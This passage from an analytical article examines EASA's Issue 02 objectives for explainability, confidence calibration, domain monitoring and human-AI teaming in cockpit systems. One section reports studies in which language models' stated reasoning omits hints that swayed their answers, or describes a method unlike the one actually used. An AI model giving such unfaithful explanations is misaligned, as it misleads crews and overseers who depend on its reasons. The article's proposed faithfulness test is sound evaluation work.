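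Typical values also produce impossible flights, such as a 25-minute flight to an airport 600 km away. The network wasn't trained on such cases, and its arbitrary outputs for them enter the sum. Sixty inputs have more than a billion billion subsets, so software has to sample them, and two runs on the same case can give slightly different shares.

To test an attribution, engineers replace the highest-ranked inputs with neutral reference values and check whether the score falls further than when they replace randomly chosen inputs. This test catches gross errors, but it relies on the same artificial inputs as the attribution. An applicant should at least fix and justify the reference values and show that the leading reason stays the same under other reasonable choices. It would also help to attribute the difference between Birch's and Alder's scores, because a factor that favours both airports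 equally does not help the captain choose between them.

### Saliency maps

For systems that work from camera images, a list of inputs is useless, since each input is a pixel. Two of the worked examples in Issue 02, Daedalean's visual landing guidance system and Boeing's automatic taxi system, are camera-based. A saliency map shades the parts of the image that mattered most to the output. A common way to make one is to calculate, for each pixel, how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly.

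EASA mentions saliency maps under EXP-03 as one of the methods for explaining single outputs. It takes them from a report it wrote with Daedalean and calls the material illustrative.

A map can look convincing for the wrong reason. Runway edges are the strongest lines in most approach images, so a method that mainly picks out edges will neatly outline the runway whatever the network has learned. Vidot and colleagues describe a test for this problem by Adebayo and colleagues. Engineers scramble the network's weights, or retrain it on randomised labels, and draw the map again. If the new map looks like the old one, the method doesn't depend on what the network learned and can't explain its behaviour.

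A method that passes may still be unfaithful in other ways, so engineers also disturb the shaded area and check whether the output changes. Fong and Vedaldi, whose work Vidot and colleagues summarise, use disturbances to produce the map itself, which marks the smallest area whose disturbance makes the network's confidence in the right answer drop. Fong and Vedaldi argued that the disturbance should resemble something natural, such as blur. If engineers instead pasted a black square over the touchdown zone in a landing camera's image, the network might be reacting to the square, which is itself unusual.

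Even a faithful saliency map shows only where the relevant pixels are. It shades the touchdown zone equally whether the network relied on the painted markings or on the black rubber left by tyres. A network that relied on the rubber might miss a newly resurfaced runway, which has none. An engineer can test for this with more images, but a pilot on final approach can't. An outline of the detected runway drawn over the camera picture would probably help her more, because she can compare it with the view through the windscreen.

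### Simpler stand-ins and "what if" explanations

Local approximation is one of several methods that use surrogates, which are simple models that imitate the network. LIME, a widely used version, creates many slight variations of the case, runs the network on all of them, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation.

How often the surrogate and the network disagree is the obvious measure of faithfulness, but it can miss important errors. If they agree on 97 of 100 variations of the Birch case, the three disagreements may still lie close to a landing limit, where the captain most needs the truth. The surrogate may also give the same answers as the network for different reasons. If airports near large hospitals usually have long runways, a surrogate that uses only runway length can match a network that uses only information about hospitals.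 The captain would then be told about the runway, check it, and miss the closed emergency department.

*Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) observes that much of the explainability literature, especially from cognitive science, accepts that an explanation can be useful if it matches the system's decisions, even if it isn't the "one true" explanation. That standard seems fair for a manual that teaches pilots roughly what to expect from the adviser, but it's too weak for an explanation on the flight deck, where a crew given the wrong reason will check the wrong thing.

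Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change that would have produced a different output. LORE, another method in the survey by Vidot and colleagues, fits a decision tree to variations of the case, then extracts a rule and the changes that would flip the decision. In the survey's example from German credit data, one such change is a credit amount of 836 or less. For the diversion, the display might show "Alder would rank first if the road journey took under 20 minutes." A captain who knows that an ambulance helicopter is standing by at Alder can use this immediately.

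This kind of explanation suits EXP-17 well because anyone with access to the model can check it directly. The tester enters a road journey of 19 minutes, then one of 21, and sees whether the ranking changes. The tester has to use the network itself, not the decision tree that suggested the answer.

A true counterfactual can still mislead by leaving things out. Birch might also lose its lead if the wind rose by five knots, so a display that mentions only the road journey hides how fragile the recommendation is. Some counterfactuals are accurate but useless, such as "if the aircraft were 200 km further west". Two successful runs, at 19 and 21 minutes, also don't prove that Alder stays first at 12 minutes.

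Formal verification can settle that last point, because it proves a property for a whole range of inputs. Vidot and colleagues report that Katz and colleagues used a tool called Reluplex to check ten properties of networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The quickest proof took less than eight minutes, the longest took almost five days, and the tool timed out on two properties. An applicant could use such a tool before certification to show that, within the ODD, a shorter road journey never counts against an airport, but it would be too slow to use in the three minutes before a turn.

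### Should the model explain itself?

All the methods described so far add an explanation to a model that people can't read. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argued against this. If an explanation agreed with the black box in every case, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its users can't tell where. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often small when the data consist of a moderate number of meaningful quantities.

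The diversion adviser is close to the case she had in mind. Its inputs are times, distances, fuel figures and weather reports, which pilots already understand. A scoring rule might subtract one point for each minute to hospital and five for a forecast thunderstorm, and exclude any runway that is too short. The calculation would be the explanation, and EXP-17 would be very easy to meet. In air traffic control, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) mentions a rule-based agent that resolves conflicts between two aircraft using a human controller's typical strategies. The reason for such an agent's clearance is the rule it applied.

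Interpretable models have limits too. A decision tree with four thousand branches can be read in principle, but a crew couldn't read it in a cockpit, and a short extract from it is again a simplified explanation that may be wrong. The scoring rule could also be clear but badly chosen. The crew or an inspector could then see that five points is too few for a thunderstorm, though, which they couldn't do with a network.

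The strongest reply to Rudin concerns images. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) describe linear models as easy to interpret and open to mathematical proof, but poor at complex problems with many dimensions, where they rate neural networks as effective. Vidot and colleagues add that nobody can write down every way a runway may look in all weather, light and sensor conditions, so developers collect millions of images instead. A rule-based runway detector would need such a description.

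Rudin thought that some image classifiers could be interpretable too. She pointed to networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples, so that the comparison is both the reasoning and the explanation. Vidot and colleagues describe a related network that finds the most similar training images at each of its layers and rates a prediction as less credible if their labels differ from it. A pilot could in theory see which known runway the system matched to the view ahead. However, the network's measure of similarity is learned and may differ from a pilot's.

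A more practical compromise is to divide the system. A network finds the runway in the image, and ordinary code computes the aircraft's deviation from the centreline and decides whether to warn. People can then check the network's output against the runway's actual position and read the rules in the code. This meets Rudin's demand only in part, but it confines the black box to the task that seems to require one.

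The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told the trade publisher Halldale (*Navigating the Runway*) that it considers "black box" systems unsuitable for aircraft, safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance. By "black box" it means systems whose inputs, processing and decision-making nobody can understand or track. It also holds that labelling a system as AI doesn't justify controlling or understanding it less than other equipment.

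EASA's approach is more permissive, since it accepts that a model may remain partly opaque and that the applicant may have to compensate for this. The association's position is convincing for the diversion adviser, where a readable model is feasible and a network would need a good justification. Applied strictly to camera-based systems, it would probably exclude them all, including a runway detector whose mistakes a pilot can see at a glance. Its effect also depends on what "track" means. If a complete record of inputs and outputs were enough, most networks would qualify, but such a record can show what a network did without showing why.

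### Explanations written by language models

A cockpit voice assistant may well use a large language model, which can produce a fluent reason for anything. EASA classes such generative systems as hybrid techniques, which Issue 02 does not yet cover. They matter here because their explanations are the most persuasive and the least tied to the process that produced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. In the other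 cases, the reasoning gave different grounds for the answer. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is true.

Another 2025 Anthropic study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined the internal features a model used to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, in which you carry the one. The answer was correct, but the explanation did not match the process the researchers had found inside the model.

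Both studies used models that have since been replaced, and their percentages won't apply to a cockpit assistant built today, but a tester could still use their method. The tester could add a note that the captain prefers Alder, then check whether the assistant switches its recommendation to Alder and whether its explanation mentions the preference. If the assistant switches but its explanation cites the weather instead, it fails EXP-17.

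The weakness also appears outside language models. Vidot and colleagues describe an earlier system that wrote explanations of a classifier's decisions about bird pictures. Its training rewarded sentences for describing the picture and for mentioning features distinctive of the species, whether or not the classifier had used those features.

In the safest design for the adviser, the ranking component would compute the deciding factor and the strongest alternative, and the voice assistant's language model would only put them into words. Ordinary code could then check every number in the sentence against the ranking component's record before the captain hears it. The assistant would be less conversational, because it couldn't answer questions for which the ranking component hasn't computed a reply.

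### How far to believe a confidence figure

An explanation can be faithful even when the output is wrong, so Issue 02 also requires information on when to doubt the system. EXP-04 requires the system to indicate the level of confidence in the learned component's output, and EXP-07 requires it to monitor that this confidence stays within a specified level. A network that classifies images usually produces a number between 0 and 1 for each class. These numbers look like probabilities, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they match how often the network is right.

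A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

$$P(\text{output is correct}\mid \hat p=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p\text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the confidence the system reports. Of all the outputs it reports with 90% confidence, nine in ten should be correct. EASA mentions calibration in a passage on models that replace physical simulations, but its definition of a calibrated model as one that "produces calibrated probabilities" is circular and gives an applicant little guidance.

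In practice, engineers sort the outputs into *M* groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

For each group *m*, $n_m$ is the number of outputs, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share that was correct and $\text{conf}_m$ is the average confidence. The total number of outputs is *n*. Suppose a runway detector reports 90% confidence on 100 images and is right on 80 of them, then reports 70% confidence on another 100 and is right on 68. Each group has half the images, so the error is half of 0.10 plus half of 0.02, or 0.06.

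A system can have a low calibration error and still be dangerous. For example, a detector might be right on 855 of 900 approaches in clear air and 50 of 100 in mist, or 905 of 1,000 overall. If it reports 90.5% confidence every time, its calibration error is zero, but a pilot in mist will see 90.5% even though the detector is right only half the time there.

Keane and colleagues have a plan for assuring a simulation of British airspace that predicts aircraft trajectories. They want the range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the predictions to contain the real value 95% of the time. They also limit how wide that range may be, because a model could otherwise reach 95% with ranges too wide to use. They intend to make separate claims for different manoeuvres and aircraft types, so that good results for one type can't hide poor results for another.

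For descending Boeing 737-800s, the predicted and actual distributions of the time to the bottom of descent differed by 31.8 seconds on one statistical measure, roughly the average shift needed to make them match. Keane and colleagues set no fixed threshold for an acceptable difference, partly because the standard industry model makes single predictions and so offers no distribution to compare with. As a starting point, they check whether the distributions appear similar and whether new versions of their own model improve on earlier ones.

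Trajectory predictions have a right answer, because radar shows where the aircraft went, but a recommended diversion doesn't. If the crew land at Birch and the passenger recovers, nobody learns what would have happened at Alder, so "85% confidence in Birch" can't be calibrated in the sense of the formula. An applicant could define correctness as agreement with a panel of experienced captains, but the display should then make clear that the figure predicts the captains' opinion. It may be more honest to report confidence only in parts of the answer that later events can confirm, such as the arrival time and the weather on landing.

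### Warnings that the system is out of its depth

Calibration also holds only under conditions similar to those tested. Outside the ODD, a network may give wrong answers with high confidence. The European Cockpit Association warned Halldale that AI systems may stop giving answers at the limits of the ODD, or invent them without alerting the user. EXP-05 therefore requires the system to monitor separately whether its inputs lie within the ODD, both in the range of each parameter and in their distribution.

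Ordinary code can easily check whether a value is within range. It can enforce the adviser's 2,000-metre runway limit, for example, and will be wrong only if the database is wrong. Checking whether a case falls within the distribution of the training data is much harder, because a 2,100-metre runway, snow, dusk and a strong crosswind may each be within limits even though the training data contain no case that combines them.

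*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains why developers can't fill all such gaps in advance. EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into boxes and checking the data in each. With ten intervals per parameter, three parameters give a thousand boxes, but ten parameters give ten billion. No data set will fill that many, so the monitor has to estimate whether an unfamiliar combination is close enough to familiar ones, and some of those estimates will be wrong.

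Even a small rate of mistakes matters a great deal if departures from the ODD are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 lies outside the ODD. The monitor detects 99% of these and raises a false alarm on 1% of the inputs that are inside. Out of 100,000 inputs, the result is:

| | Outside the ODD | Inside the ODD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No warning | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
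| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 warnings are correct. A crew would therefore find about ten out of eleven warnings false, even though a supplier could truthfully advertise the monitor as 99% accurate.

Even if the monitor caught all 100 cases, the share of correct warnings would still be about 9%. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%, but a monitor made less sensitive to avoid false alarms usually misses more real cases. If detection fell to 80%, the crew would get roughly 180 warnings, 80 of them correct, instead of 1,098. The monitor would miss 20 real cases instead of one.

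Whether 9% is tolerable depends on what the crew must do in response to a warning. If the captain only has to spend ten seconds checking a weather report, ten wasted checks for each useful one may be acceptable. If the crew must go around, the false alarms would themselves become a hazard. After a year of warnings that were nearly all false, a crew may also dismiss a real one.

The figures also apply to each input separately, so at ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means six false warnings a minute. Designers can reduce this by requiring several suspicious images in a row before the system warns, but the benefit is limited because a reflection that triggers the monitor in one image will probably still be there in the next.

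Under EXP-18, training and instructions for end users must include procedures for handling the outputs of both kinds of monitoring. These procedures should vary with how often inputs fall outside the ODD, because a single instruction would not suit all warnings. In snow at dusk, 1 input in 20 might lie outside the ODD, and about 84% of the same monitor's warnings would then be correct. Under a sensible procedure, crews could stop using the system after a warning in such conditions and cross-check it after a warning on a clear day.

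Under EXP-19, information on unsafe operating conditions has to enable end users to take corrective action in good time. From a message such as "Runway at Birch: snow, few similar cases. Check braking report", the captain can see what is unusual and what to do about it. A light labelled "AI outside domain" would hardly be enough. The more specific message also means that a false alarm takes less of her time, since she can see within seconds that the runway is clear.

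Nobody can know the real base rate before the system enters service. EXP-08 lists the monitoring results among the data to be recorded, so the applicant can later count how many warnings were correct and compare that with what the pilots were taught to expect.

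## What does it mean for a person and an AI system to work as a team?

Explanations and warnings may be enough for a captain who decides and acts for herself. At Level 2 the system does part of the work, so she also has to know which part, whether it is going well and how to take it back. EASA covers this under human-AI teaming, in nine further objectives of Issue 02 (HF-01 to HF-09). The two forms of teaming, cooperation and collaboration, have very different requirements for the system.

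### Cooperation and collaboration

In cooperation (Level 2A), the system helps the end user reach her own goal. The designers fix the division of tasks in advance, and the end user directs the work. The system gives her feedback on the decisions and actions it carries out. The two don't need a shared view of the situation, and EASA doesn't consider communication a paramount capability for cooperation.

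In collaboration (Level 2B), the person and the system pursue a common goal and work out the solution together. This requires a shared view of the situation, an exchange of arguments, and the ability to change the plan and the division of tasks during the operation.

| | Cooperation (2A) | Collaboration (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The end user's own | Common to user and system |
| Division of tasks | Fixed during design | Can change in real time |
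| View of the situation | Need not be shared | Shared |
| Communication | Feedback on decisions and actions | Two-way, including argument |
| End user's authority | Full | Partial |

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval. At Level 2A, the user can cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At Level 2B, the user can still intervene in every action, but the system makes some decisions in "relative independence". The user may therefore learn of a decision only when the system starts to act on it, and can then intervene effectively only if enough time remains.

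EASA uses a descent to illustrate task sharing. The pilot and the system have a common goal, which is to manage the flight profile. The system controls speed with the throttles and airbrakes, while the pilot controls the aircraft's attitude and trim. The pilot does not operate the throttles, because a task cannot be assigned to both the person and the system at the same time.

Two more terms describe how far this division of tasks can change. The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that the system could receive, and it stays fixed at both Level 2A and Level 2B. The allocation pattern is the set of tasks the system has at a given moment. For example, a system that manages altitude might control only speed in cruise, but speed, flaps, ailerons and thrust during the initial climb. Designers define these patterns beforehand at Level 2A, whereas the patterns are dynamic at Level 2B.

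If *n* tasks can each move independently between pilot and system, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of task allocation, or 16 for four tasks and 4,096 for twelve. EASA expects the applicant to ensure that the system has access to the data it needs in each potential pattern. A sensible applicant would permit perhaps a dozen patterns, test those, and let the pilot and the system switch among them in flight.

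Boeing's automatic taxi system, one of the use cases in Issue 02, shows how hard it can be to distinguish the two levels. The system receives the ground controller's spoken clearance, reads it back over the radio, plans a route and displays it. Once the crew have confirmed the route and activated the system, it steers, brakes and sets the thrust. The use case classifies it as Level 2A because its task is predefined and the crew can override it. But the system reads back the clearance without waiting for human approval. The use case acknowledges that this leaves the crew with only partial authority, which is the distinguishing feature of Level 2B. Its reason for keeping the lower classification is that a system belongs at the level it most resembles, even if it has one or a few features of a higher level.

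Under EASA's own classification guidance, a system that meets several levels takes the highest of them, not the one it most resembles, and an applicant in doubt should assume the higher level. The difference hardly matters for the taxi system, since the crew hear the readback and can correct it. As a general rule, though, the guidance is much safer, because under the "most resembles" test a company could let its system make more and more independent decisions and still keep it at Level 2A, where most of the requirements for collaboration don't apply.

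### Proxima, the co-pilot EASA invented

When EASA wrote Issue 02, most of the use cases that industry proposed were at Level 1, and EASA knew of no compelling Level 2 example outside research. The AI task force of its Scientific Committee therefore invented one called Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for a large transport aeroplane with a single human pilot. Proxima would configure the aircraft, make entries in the flight management system, handle the radio, and identify and manage failures. It would also use cameras and sensors to estimate the pilot's workload and condition, and adjust its support accordingly.

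Issue 02 contains surprisingly little on what Proxima would be good for. Its passage on expected benefits mentions lower workload and help with a radio frequency heard over poor audio, but it seems to be left over from a different use case, one about suggesting radio frequencies. Proxima is still a useful test of the teaming objectives, whether or not an airliner should ever fly with one pilot, because it is meant to have all the capabilities they require.

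In EASA's scenario, a flight from Paris to Frankfurt is on approach when the automated flight control system fails and the autopilot disengages. The pilot must then fly by hand without a break, and she decides to continue to a landing on runway 25R. Proxima monitors the aircraft, the pilot and any deviation, and may start a conversation, act on aircraft systems or speak to the controller.

The outline ends there, so the following details are invented. The controller clears the aircraft down to 4,000 feet and gives an altimeter setting of 998 hectopascals. The pilot, busy with the controls, sets 1008. Her altimeter reads almost 300 feet too high, so when she levels off at an indicated 4,000 feet, she will be at about 3,700.

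### Building a picture of the situation and sharing it

HF-01 requires the system to build its own situation representation, the term EASA uses for the machine's counterpart of situation awareness to avoid personifying AI. The system combines data on the environment, itself and the end user, and processes them to project how the situation will develop in the near future. The applicant has to supply relevant data over a long enough period, and a computer that can process them at a speed the user would find acceptable.

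After the autopilot fails, Proxima's representation would include the aircraft's height and speed, the failure messages, the controller's clearance, the pilot's control movements and the resulting flight path. EASA expects that such a representation could be far more detailed and thorough than the user's own. A more detailed representation can still be wrong. If a faulty airspeed sensor caused the autopilot to disconnect, Proxima's representation may contain the same false reading when the pilot relies on it most.

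Under HF-02, the system should use its representation to reinforce the pilot's awareness. EASA wants it to pass on only what suits the phase of the operation and the pilot's requests and current tasks. In the example, one line would do: "Altimeter set to 1008. Controller gave 998."

HF-03 then calls for shared situation awareness, but the drafting is flawed. Under the means of compliance, the applicant should ensure that the shared awareness "reflects that of the end user", and the system should be able to modify its picture at the user's request. The pilot believes that the setting is 1008 and that she is at 4,000 feet. A shared picture that reflects her belief would contain the same mistake, and the one-line warning would disappear. If she answers the warning with "No, it's 1008", Proxima would have to overwrite a correct value with a wrong one.

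On a more charitable reading, the system may need to represent what the pilot believes in order to find where her belief departs from the data. EASA describes Proxima as able to identify mismatches between its own information and what the pilot's displays show her. Letting the pilot correct the system is also useful, because she sometimes has better information than the sensors do. For example, she can see that the runway lights are on when a database lists them as out of service.

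The objective should therefore require the system to keep the two pictures separate. Proxima could store the received value with its source, the value the pilot appears to be using, and the value both have agreed to work with. The pilot's correction would change the agreed value without deleting the source, and the display would show the difference until one of them asked the controller to repeat the setting. Several later objectives depend on this separation because they require the system to challenge the user's plan, which it can't do if it has already adopted the user's view of the facts.

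Estimating what a pilot believes is difficult. Eye tracking, one of the inputs listed for Proxima, can show that the pilot looked at the altimeter setting, but not that she compared it with the clearance. A careful design would treat her belief as unknown until she says or does something that reveals it.

### Asking the pilot for a second check

In today's cockpits and control centres, a second person must check certain actions. HF-04 extends this practice to AI. If procedures require someone to validate a decision the system has made, the system must be able to request a cross-check from the end user. EASA's reasons for the practice are that it catches errors and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing.

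Say the controller now offers runway 25L instead of 25R. Proxima is responsible for entries in the flight management system, so it prepares the new approach and asks the pilot to confirm it. The means of compliance require it to ask early enough for her to intervene, and to use a channel she isn't already using, such as a display while she is listening to the radio.

In a crew of two, the pilot who isn't flying usually checks the entry. On this flight, the only person who can check it is also hand-flying an aircraft with a failed autopilot. She may glance at the screen and say "confirmed", which would satisfy the procedure but catch very few errors. Her best answer could well be to refuse the new runway. Proxima would help more by telling her what the change involves ("new approach, six entries to check") before prompting her to validate the result.

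HF-04 also doesn't specify what happens if she doesn't answer. For a runway change, silence should leave the old runway in place, but for an urgent action, waiting for a reply could be more dangerous than acting. The applicant has to choose a default for each type of decision, and the pilot has to learn these defaults in training, since she won't have time to look them up.

It is not entirely clear who has to meet HF-04. The introduction to this group of objectives applies them to collaboration, but the text on HF-04 also requires Level 2A systems to give feedback that lets the user double-check or veto any decision or action. An applicant with a taxi system would therefore be unwise to skip HF-04.

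### Disagreeing, and taking no for an answer

Three of the objectives concern disagreement. Under HF-05, the system should identify a suboptimal strategy in complex situations during normal operations and argue for a better one. HF-06 applies to abnormal operations. HF-08 is more general and requires the system to propose alternatives and support its positions.

HF-05 addresses EASA's concern about cognitive tunnelling, in which a person under high workload fixes on one solution and stops considering others. The system should predict the result of the user's actions and compare it with its own solution, in terms such as time, workload or miles flown. For example, before the autopilot failed, Proxima might have calculated that slowing down ten miles earlier would avoid a rushed descent.

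The objective and its means of compliance set different thresholds for when the system should speak up. The objective refers to a suboptimal strategy, but under the means of compliance the system should make a proposal whenever its solution differs from the user's. Two good descents can differ by thirty seconds, and a co-pilot who raised every such difference would be hard to work with. Which plan is better also depends on how the designers weigh the criteria. If a plan saves three minutes but adds two radio calls, someone has to decide in advance how much time saved justifies an extra call for a busy pilot. Issue 02 doesn't provide these weights, so the applicant would have to propose them, along with a minimum gain below which the system makes no proposal.

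A corollary to HF-05 requires the system to "process and act upon" a rejection, which most obviously means dropping the proposal and supporting the pilot's plan. But crews learn to repeat a concern if it affects safety, and EASA wants Proxima to match the crew resource management (the trained habits of communication and mutual checking) of a two-pilot cockpit. A workable rule might depend on what is at stake. The system should not repeat a rejected proposal about saving time, but it should repeat a rejected warning about the altimeter if the aircraft descends towards a minimum altitude with the wrong setting.

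For HF-08, EASA describes two ways of reaching agreement. The person and the system can develop a solution together, or each can work alone and then present a result. Working alone first has an advantage that Issue 02 doesn't mention. A pilot who sees Proxima's plan before forming her own may look for reasons to accept it, whereas comparing two plans made separately can reveal mistakes in either. Working alone first also takes more of her time, and few pilots hand-flying an approach could spare any.

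Under HF-08, the system also selects which information to present in support of its position. This creates a risk that it will leave out information a person needs to judge that position. For example, if the shorter route that Proxima recommends passes near a storm, the best argument for the route would leave out the storm. EASA's requirement under EXP-17 for valid explanations ought to apply to arguments too, and preferably the system should also have to present the main point against its proposal. The guidance on HF-05 treats the system's reasoning as operational explainability, but it cites EXP-05, which covers monitoring whether inputs lie within the ODD. This is presumably a numbering error, but it leaves applicants to guess which explanation objectives an argument has to meet.

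HF-06 applies once the autopilot has failed. The system should identify the problem, then share its diagNosis, including the root cause, a strategy for resolving the problem and the expected consequences. Proxima might announce, "Autopilot lost. Flight control computer fault. Continue by hand. Automatic landing unavailable." A corollary requires the system to process the user's arguments as well. If Proxima had proposed diverting to an airport with a longer runway, the pilot could answer that the wind at Frankfurt is calm and that a diversion means another forty minutes of hand-flying. The system would have to include both facts in a new comparison, rather than just acknowledge them and repeat its recommendation.

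The means of compliance for HF-06 are narrower than the objective and deal mostly with failures of the AI-based system itself or of the services it depends on. In EASA's example, a system that issues clearances to aircraft by voice should be able to detect that its transmitter has failed and that nobody is receiving them. EASA wants the system to diagnose only within its allocated tasks. Proxima may diagnose the autopilot because its designers included failure management in its allocation scheme. A system without that task could meet HF-06 without helping with an autopilot failure.

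### Judging the pilot's decisions

HF-07 goes further than any of the others by requiring the system, in a time-critical situation, to detect "poor decision-making" by the end user, alert her and help her. This requires a standard for poor decisions, and EASA supplies only part of one. It says that a decision can be judged only against the information the person had and the goals she had to balance, and that a single decision rarely needs to be perfect because later ones can correct it.

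Both points are sensible, and they make the objective harder to meet. Proxima has information that the pilot lacks. If she continues an approach because she doesn't know that the wind has shifted, her decision is reasonable given what she knows, so it isn't poor by EASA's own standard. The alert should still tell her about the wind, but without questioning her judgement. Later in the same guidance, the system is supposed to look for a "more optimal" suggestion. That is a much lower bar than a poor decision, because almost every hurried decision is less than optimal.

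A more practical standard would use limits that already exist. Many airlines require a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) if an approach is not stable by a set height, often 1,000 feet above the airport. If the aircraft is 25 knots too fast at that height and the pilot continues, Proxima can compare her action with a rule she accepted before the flight, without needing a theory of good judgement. This would give the authority something to test, but it would cover only decisions for which a rule exists, so it would miss a poor choice between two permitted options.

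Time limits what HF-07 can achieve. An airliner on a normal approach descends about 700 feet a minute, so it reaches the ground about 86 seconds after passing 1,000 feet. If the system needs 20 seconds to be sure of the problem, the spoken alert lasts 6 seconds and the pilot takes 10 seconds to understand and act, the aircraft will have descended 420 feet. The system will be wrong more often if it alerts earlier, but the alert soon becomes useless if the system waits until it is certain. EASA asks for enough time for the user to act but gives no figure for late or false alerts.

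#### Voice stress

EASA suggests detecting time-critical situations from the phase of flight, how quickly the user operates the system, or stress patterns in the user's voice. It also mentions voice stress as a clue that a decision may be too quick or that the person hasn't weighed alternatives.

Voice stress is a poor clue to the quality of a decision. A pilot hand-flying after a failure will probably sound stressed throughout the approach, whether her decisions are good or bad, while a calm pilot who has misread the altimeter will sound fine. Voice stress may have some value as a sign that a pilot is busy, but Proxima could get much of the same information from the failed autopilot and her constant control inputs.

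The AI Act also poses a legal difficulty, because it bans emotion recognition at work except for safety purposes. Proxima's possible inputs include voice, pupil size, heart activity and brain signals, and its table of interfaces lists "Emotions". EASA links the facial inputs to detecting the pilot's state, workload and fatigue, which seems to be a safety purpose. How the ban applies to certified aircraft equipment is also debatable, since the Act regulates such equipment mainly through aviation law.

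An applicant relying on the exception should be able to show that the signal improves safety. If Proxima detects rushed decisions equally well without the microphone, the safety case for analysing the pilot's voice is weak. The recordings must also still serve safety after the flight has landed. An airline that used the stress recordings to choose which pilots to promote would struggle to justify that as a safety purpose.

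Calling a colleague's decision poor is also a social act. When a human co-pilot does it, the captain knows how experienced he is and whether he tends to worry. When Proxima does it, she can judge the alert's reliability only from training and past flights. The wording therefore matters, because "Speed 25 above limit. Go around?" gives her a fact and an option, while "Poor decision detected" would give her a judgement to dispute at 900 feet, when she has little time.

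### Changing who does what in flight

HF-09 requires that the system can change how tasks are divided, accept a change, or both. EASA distinguishes large adjustments from small ones. The pilot could tell the system to take over communication for the rest of the flight, or she could ask it to perform a single check while she talks on the radio. After the autopilot failure, handing radio communication to Proxima would be an obvious first step.

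In a human crew, airline policy assigns the roles of pilot flying and pilot monitoring. For collaborative systems, EASA expects roles and tasks to be defined during development instead. Airlines could still tailor the system, but only as far as the manufacturer allowed. An airline that wanted its pilots to make all emergency calls themselves would need software with that option.

The rule against giving one task to both parties prevents them from making conflicting throttle inputs, but a task can still end up with neither. Suppose the pilot says "take the radio" while the controller is talking, and the system doesn't register the words. The next call goes unanswered because she thinks the radio is no longer her job. Human pilots guard against this with a spoken exchange when they transfer control ("you have control", "I have control"). HF-09 would be stronger if it also required confirmation,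 kept the task with its present owner until the other party had confirmed the transfer, and required the display to always show who has the task.

Because HF-09 says "and/or", an applicant could build a system that only accepts changes from the pilot, or one that also makes changes itself. EASA wants both parties to "stay in the loop" so that they can react to any adjustment. But if Proxima infers from the pilot's pulse and control inputs that she is overloaded and takes the radio without asking, she loses track of the clearances when she is busiest, while asking first adds to her workload. As a compromise, she could agree to certain transfers before departure, such as "take the radio if the autopilot fails", so that in flight the system only has to announce the change. The designers would need a separate rule for incapacitation, when the system could not ask her at all.

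How well these exchanges work also depends on the means of communication, such as speech and gesture, for which Issue 02 has its own objectives.

### Is "team" the right word?

EASA justifies the word partly by predicting that AI-based systems "will soon become teammates", though it concedes that no one can yet fully comprehend the complexity of such teams. Its announcement of Issue 02 called the concept of teaming "groundbreaking".

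The nine objectives give a better reason than the forecast to treat a person and an AI system as a team. Aviation has spent decades learning how crews fail, and its remedies include cross-checks, open disagreement and clear handovers. A designer who thinks of the system as part of a team will ask how it should challenge a pilot who is making a mistake. If the designer thinks of it as a tool, that question might never come up, and the system would not alert the pilot to the altimeter error.

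One argument against this concerns accountability. A human co-pilot has reasons to be careful even when nobody is checking, because she can lose her licence and is on the same aircraft as the captain. Those reasons don't apply to Proxima. Under Issue 02, the end user remains accountable at both forms of Level 2, but at Level 2B she gives up part of her authority, so she would answer for decisions she didn't make. Captains already answer for what their co-pilots do, but the co-pilots answer for it too. With Proxima, no one else in the cockpit shares that responsibility, although the manufacturer and the airline may be liable afterwards.

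Level 2B by definition gives the AI system some operational authority, which the European Cockpit Association would not accept. It told Halldale that human operators must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and cautioned against rules that anyone could interpret as granting operational authority to AI.

The word may also lead pilots to expect too much. A human co-pilot who smells smoke will mention it, even though no procedure assigns him that task. Proxima can act only within its allocation scheme, and if it has no smoke sensor it will give no warning. A pilot who thinks of it as a teammate could take the lack of a warning as reassurance, and might be more likely to check if he thought of it as equipment with a list of functions.

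EASA seems aware of this tension. It coined "situation representation" to avoid personification, then kept "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading, with a note that AI-based systems don't have situation awareness. Yet in the text on HF-03, EASA writes of the system's "individual situation awareness". EASA could call the objectives requirements for sharing tasks without losing anything, since none of them requires the system to be a teammate in any deeper sense. The practical dispute is whether calling the system a teammate makes pilots check it less. Researchers could test that by giving two groups of pilots the same system, introducing it to one group as a teammate and to the other as a tool, and counting the planted errors each group catches.

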